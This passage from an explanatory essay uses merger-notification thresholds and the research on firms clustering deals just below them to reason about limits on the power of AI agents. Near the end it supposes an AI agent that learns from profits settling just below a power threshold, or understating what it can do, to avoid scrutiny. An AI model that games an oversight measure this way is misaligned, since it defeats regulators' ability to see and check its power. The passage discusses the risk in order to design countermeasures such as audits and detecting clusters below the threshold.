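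Nobody can list every state and goal for a real business, but a researcher could approximate the measure in a simulation. The researcher could give an agent 100 different goals in a simulated market and record its average score, then repeat the test with the agent already supplying its competitor. The difference would show how much that position was worth to the agent. The scores would depend on the agent's skill as well as its position, so both tests should use the same model.

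### What happens when people know the threshold?

Once authorities attach consequences to a measure, people have a reason to change the reading. For example, American law requires firms to notify the authorities before large mergers. In 2001, Congress raised the size threshold for notification from between $10 million and $15 million to $50 million, which cut notifications by 70%.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that after smaller deals became exempt from notification, investigations of them fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. There was no such rise among larger deals, which still required notification. This suggests that the old rule had discouraged companies from proposing many mergers.

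Exemption also made deals harder to see. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann studied more than 123,000 American mergers between 1994 and 2011, about 60% of which had no published price. After 2001, deals without a published price rose by nearly 50% relative to the others. For a subset of them, Wollmann worked out the price from the buyers' annual accounts, and most were between $10 million and $100 million. He estimated that exempt mergers between competitors after the change were worth about $658 billion, more than twice the total from published prices alone.

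These results show that firms did more deals once the limit rose, but not that they adjusted deals to fit under it. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart tested for such adjustment in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). They found an unusually large number of deals just below the limit from 2001 to 2019. The cluster moved each year as the limit rose and was absent in the hotel and property industries, where deals are exempt whatever their size. That pattern is hard to explain by chance or a preference for round numbers. Buyers in these deals paid lower premiums and more often made part of the price depend on later results, which leaves more discretion over a deal's stated value.

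Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objected that Wollmann's first study could not show that the additional mergers were anticompetitive. Later studies partly answer this objection. Kepler and colleagues found that retail prices rose after deals just below the limit. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes a study of American kidney dialysis, where the government sets most prices and clinics compete on quality. Exemption made enforcement about 90% less likely, and exempt purchases that concentrated ownership led to worse care.

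Any published threshold for the power of AI agents would create similar incentives. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value is lost to a limit, the harder companies will try to get around it. A deployer might do so deliberately, but an agent that learns from its profits could also settle just below a limit without anyone intending it, if crossing it would reduce those profits.

Staying below a threshold is harmless if an actor does so by having less power. The danger is greatest when an actor can lower the measurement while keeping the same power, as when a firm restates the value of a deal. A threshold therefore works best on something hard to fake, such as how long customers could manage without an agent. An authority should also add up the activities of connected actors, inspect a random sample of cases below the threshold, and look for clusters just below it.

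Keeping the threshold secret would keep firms from aiming just below it, but they need to know what the law requires of them, and they could probably infer the threshold from past cases. A published threshold can also deter actors above it, even if it helps others stay just below. Wollmann considers the mergers that firms never attempt, because they expect scrutiny, far more important than the ones authorities investigate.
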